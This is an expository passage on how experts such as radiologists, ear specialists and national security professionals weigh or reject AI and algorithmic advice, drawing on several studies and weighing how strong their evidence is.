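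Confidence mainly affects how readily a doctor accepts advice, so a confident doctor will reject more of an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, cites research in which more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect AI advice. They may also have rejected more correct advice, so this result alone doesn't show better judgement. The radiologists in Gaube's study rejected more of the wrong advice and less of the correct advice than the other doctors did, which is consistent with greater skill.

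### When experts refuse good advice

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public. Everyone guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and that Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by mid-2017. They then saw advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or from other people, and could revise their answers.

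Members of the public moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals moved much less than the public overall (d = 0.60) and gave little weight to either source. They were about as accurate as the public when the advice had a human label, but less accurate when it had an algorithm label, because the public made more use of advice with that label. The professionals also discounted advice from people, so they weren't especially averse to algorithms. The grant reviewers likewise gave other reviewers' scores less weight than they probably should have.

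Logg and colleagues defined expertise by occupation. The professionals made forecasts for work more often than the public, but the experiment did not establish that they were better at forecasting. Their reluctance to revise may therefore reflect confidence or seniority more than skill. Gender could also matter. All but three of the professionals were men, compared with about half of the public, and among the grant reviewers men revised their scores less often than women.

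The evidence that refusing advice made the professionals less accurate is also limited, because it comes from only three events. Tesla fell 3,770 cars short of 80,000, so the advice that success was only 20% likely had an excellent error score of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 2. If Tesla had sold just over 80,000 cars, the same advice would have scored 1.28, and ignoring it might have looked wise. The advice on sanctions did turn out badly, because it put their probability at 12% and they came two days before the deadline. The experiment is better evidence that experienced professionals discount advice than that doing so makes them much less accurate.

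Senior doctors showed a similar reluctance in a study of ear images. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final diagnosis. When the AI disagreed with them, professors of ear medicine accepted its answer 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. The professors refused 26 recommendations, and their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of those cases.

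The AI may also have been wrong in some of the other 15 cases, so this doesn't mean the professors should have accepted all its recommendations. The junior residents did worse when they refused, reaching the correct diagnosis in 8 of 48 cases. The senior residents accepted more of the AI's recommendations than the professors did, and were right after 14 of their 30 refusals. The professors' extra refusals are therefore not clear evidence of better judgement, though the numbers are small.

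Doctors may also fail to benefit from a good language model without openly rejecting its advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 doctors, some with access to a model and some without. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have trusted their own diagnoses too much, or they may have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

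The remedy depends on why a doctor refuses the AI's advice. A doctor who overestimates herself could learn from feedback on past disagreements with the AI, if someone later established who was right. An AI that sometimes declined to advise, like the one in the personal finance experiment, might also make her more willing to accept its advice. But a doctor who is better than the AI would become less accurate if she accepted its advice more often. A hospital can't tell these doctors apart by their rank or by how sure they sound, so it would have to test them on cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong.
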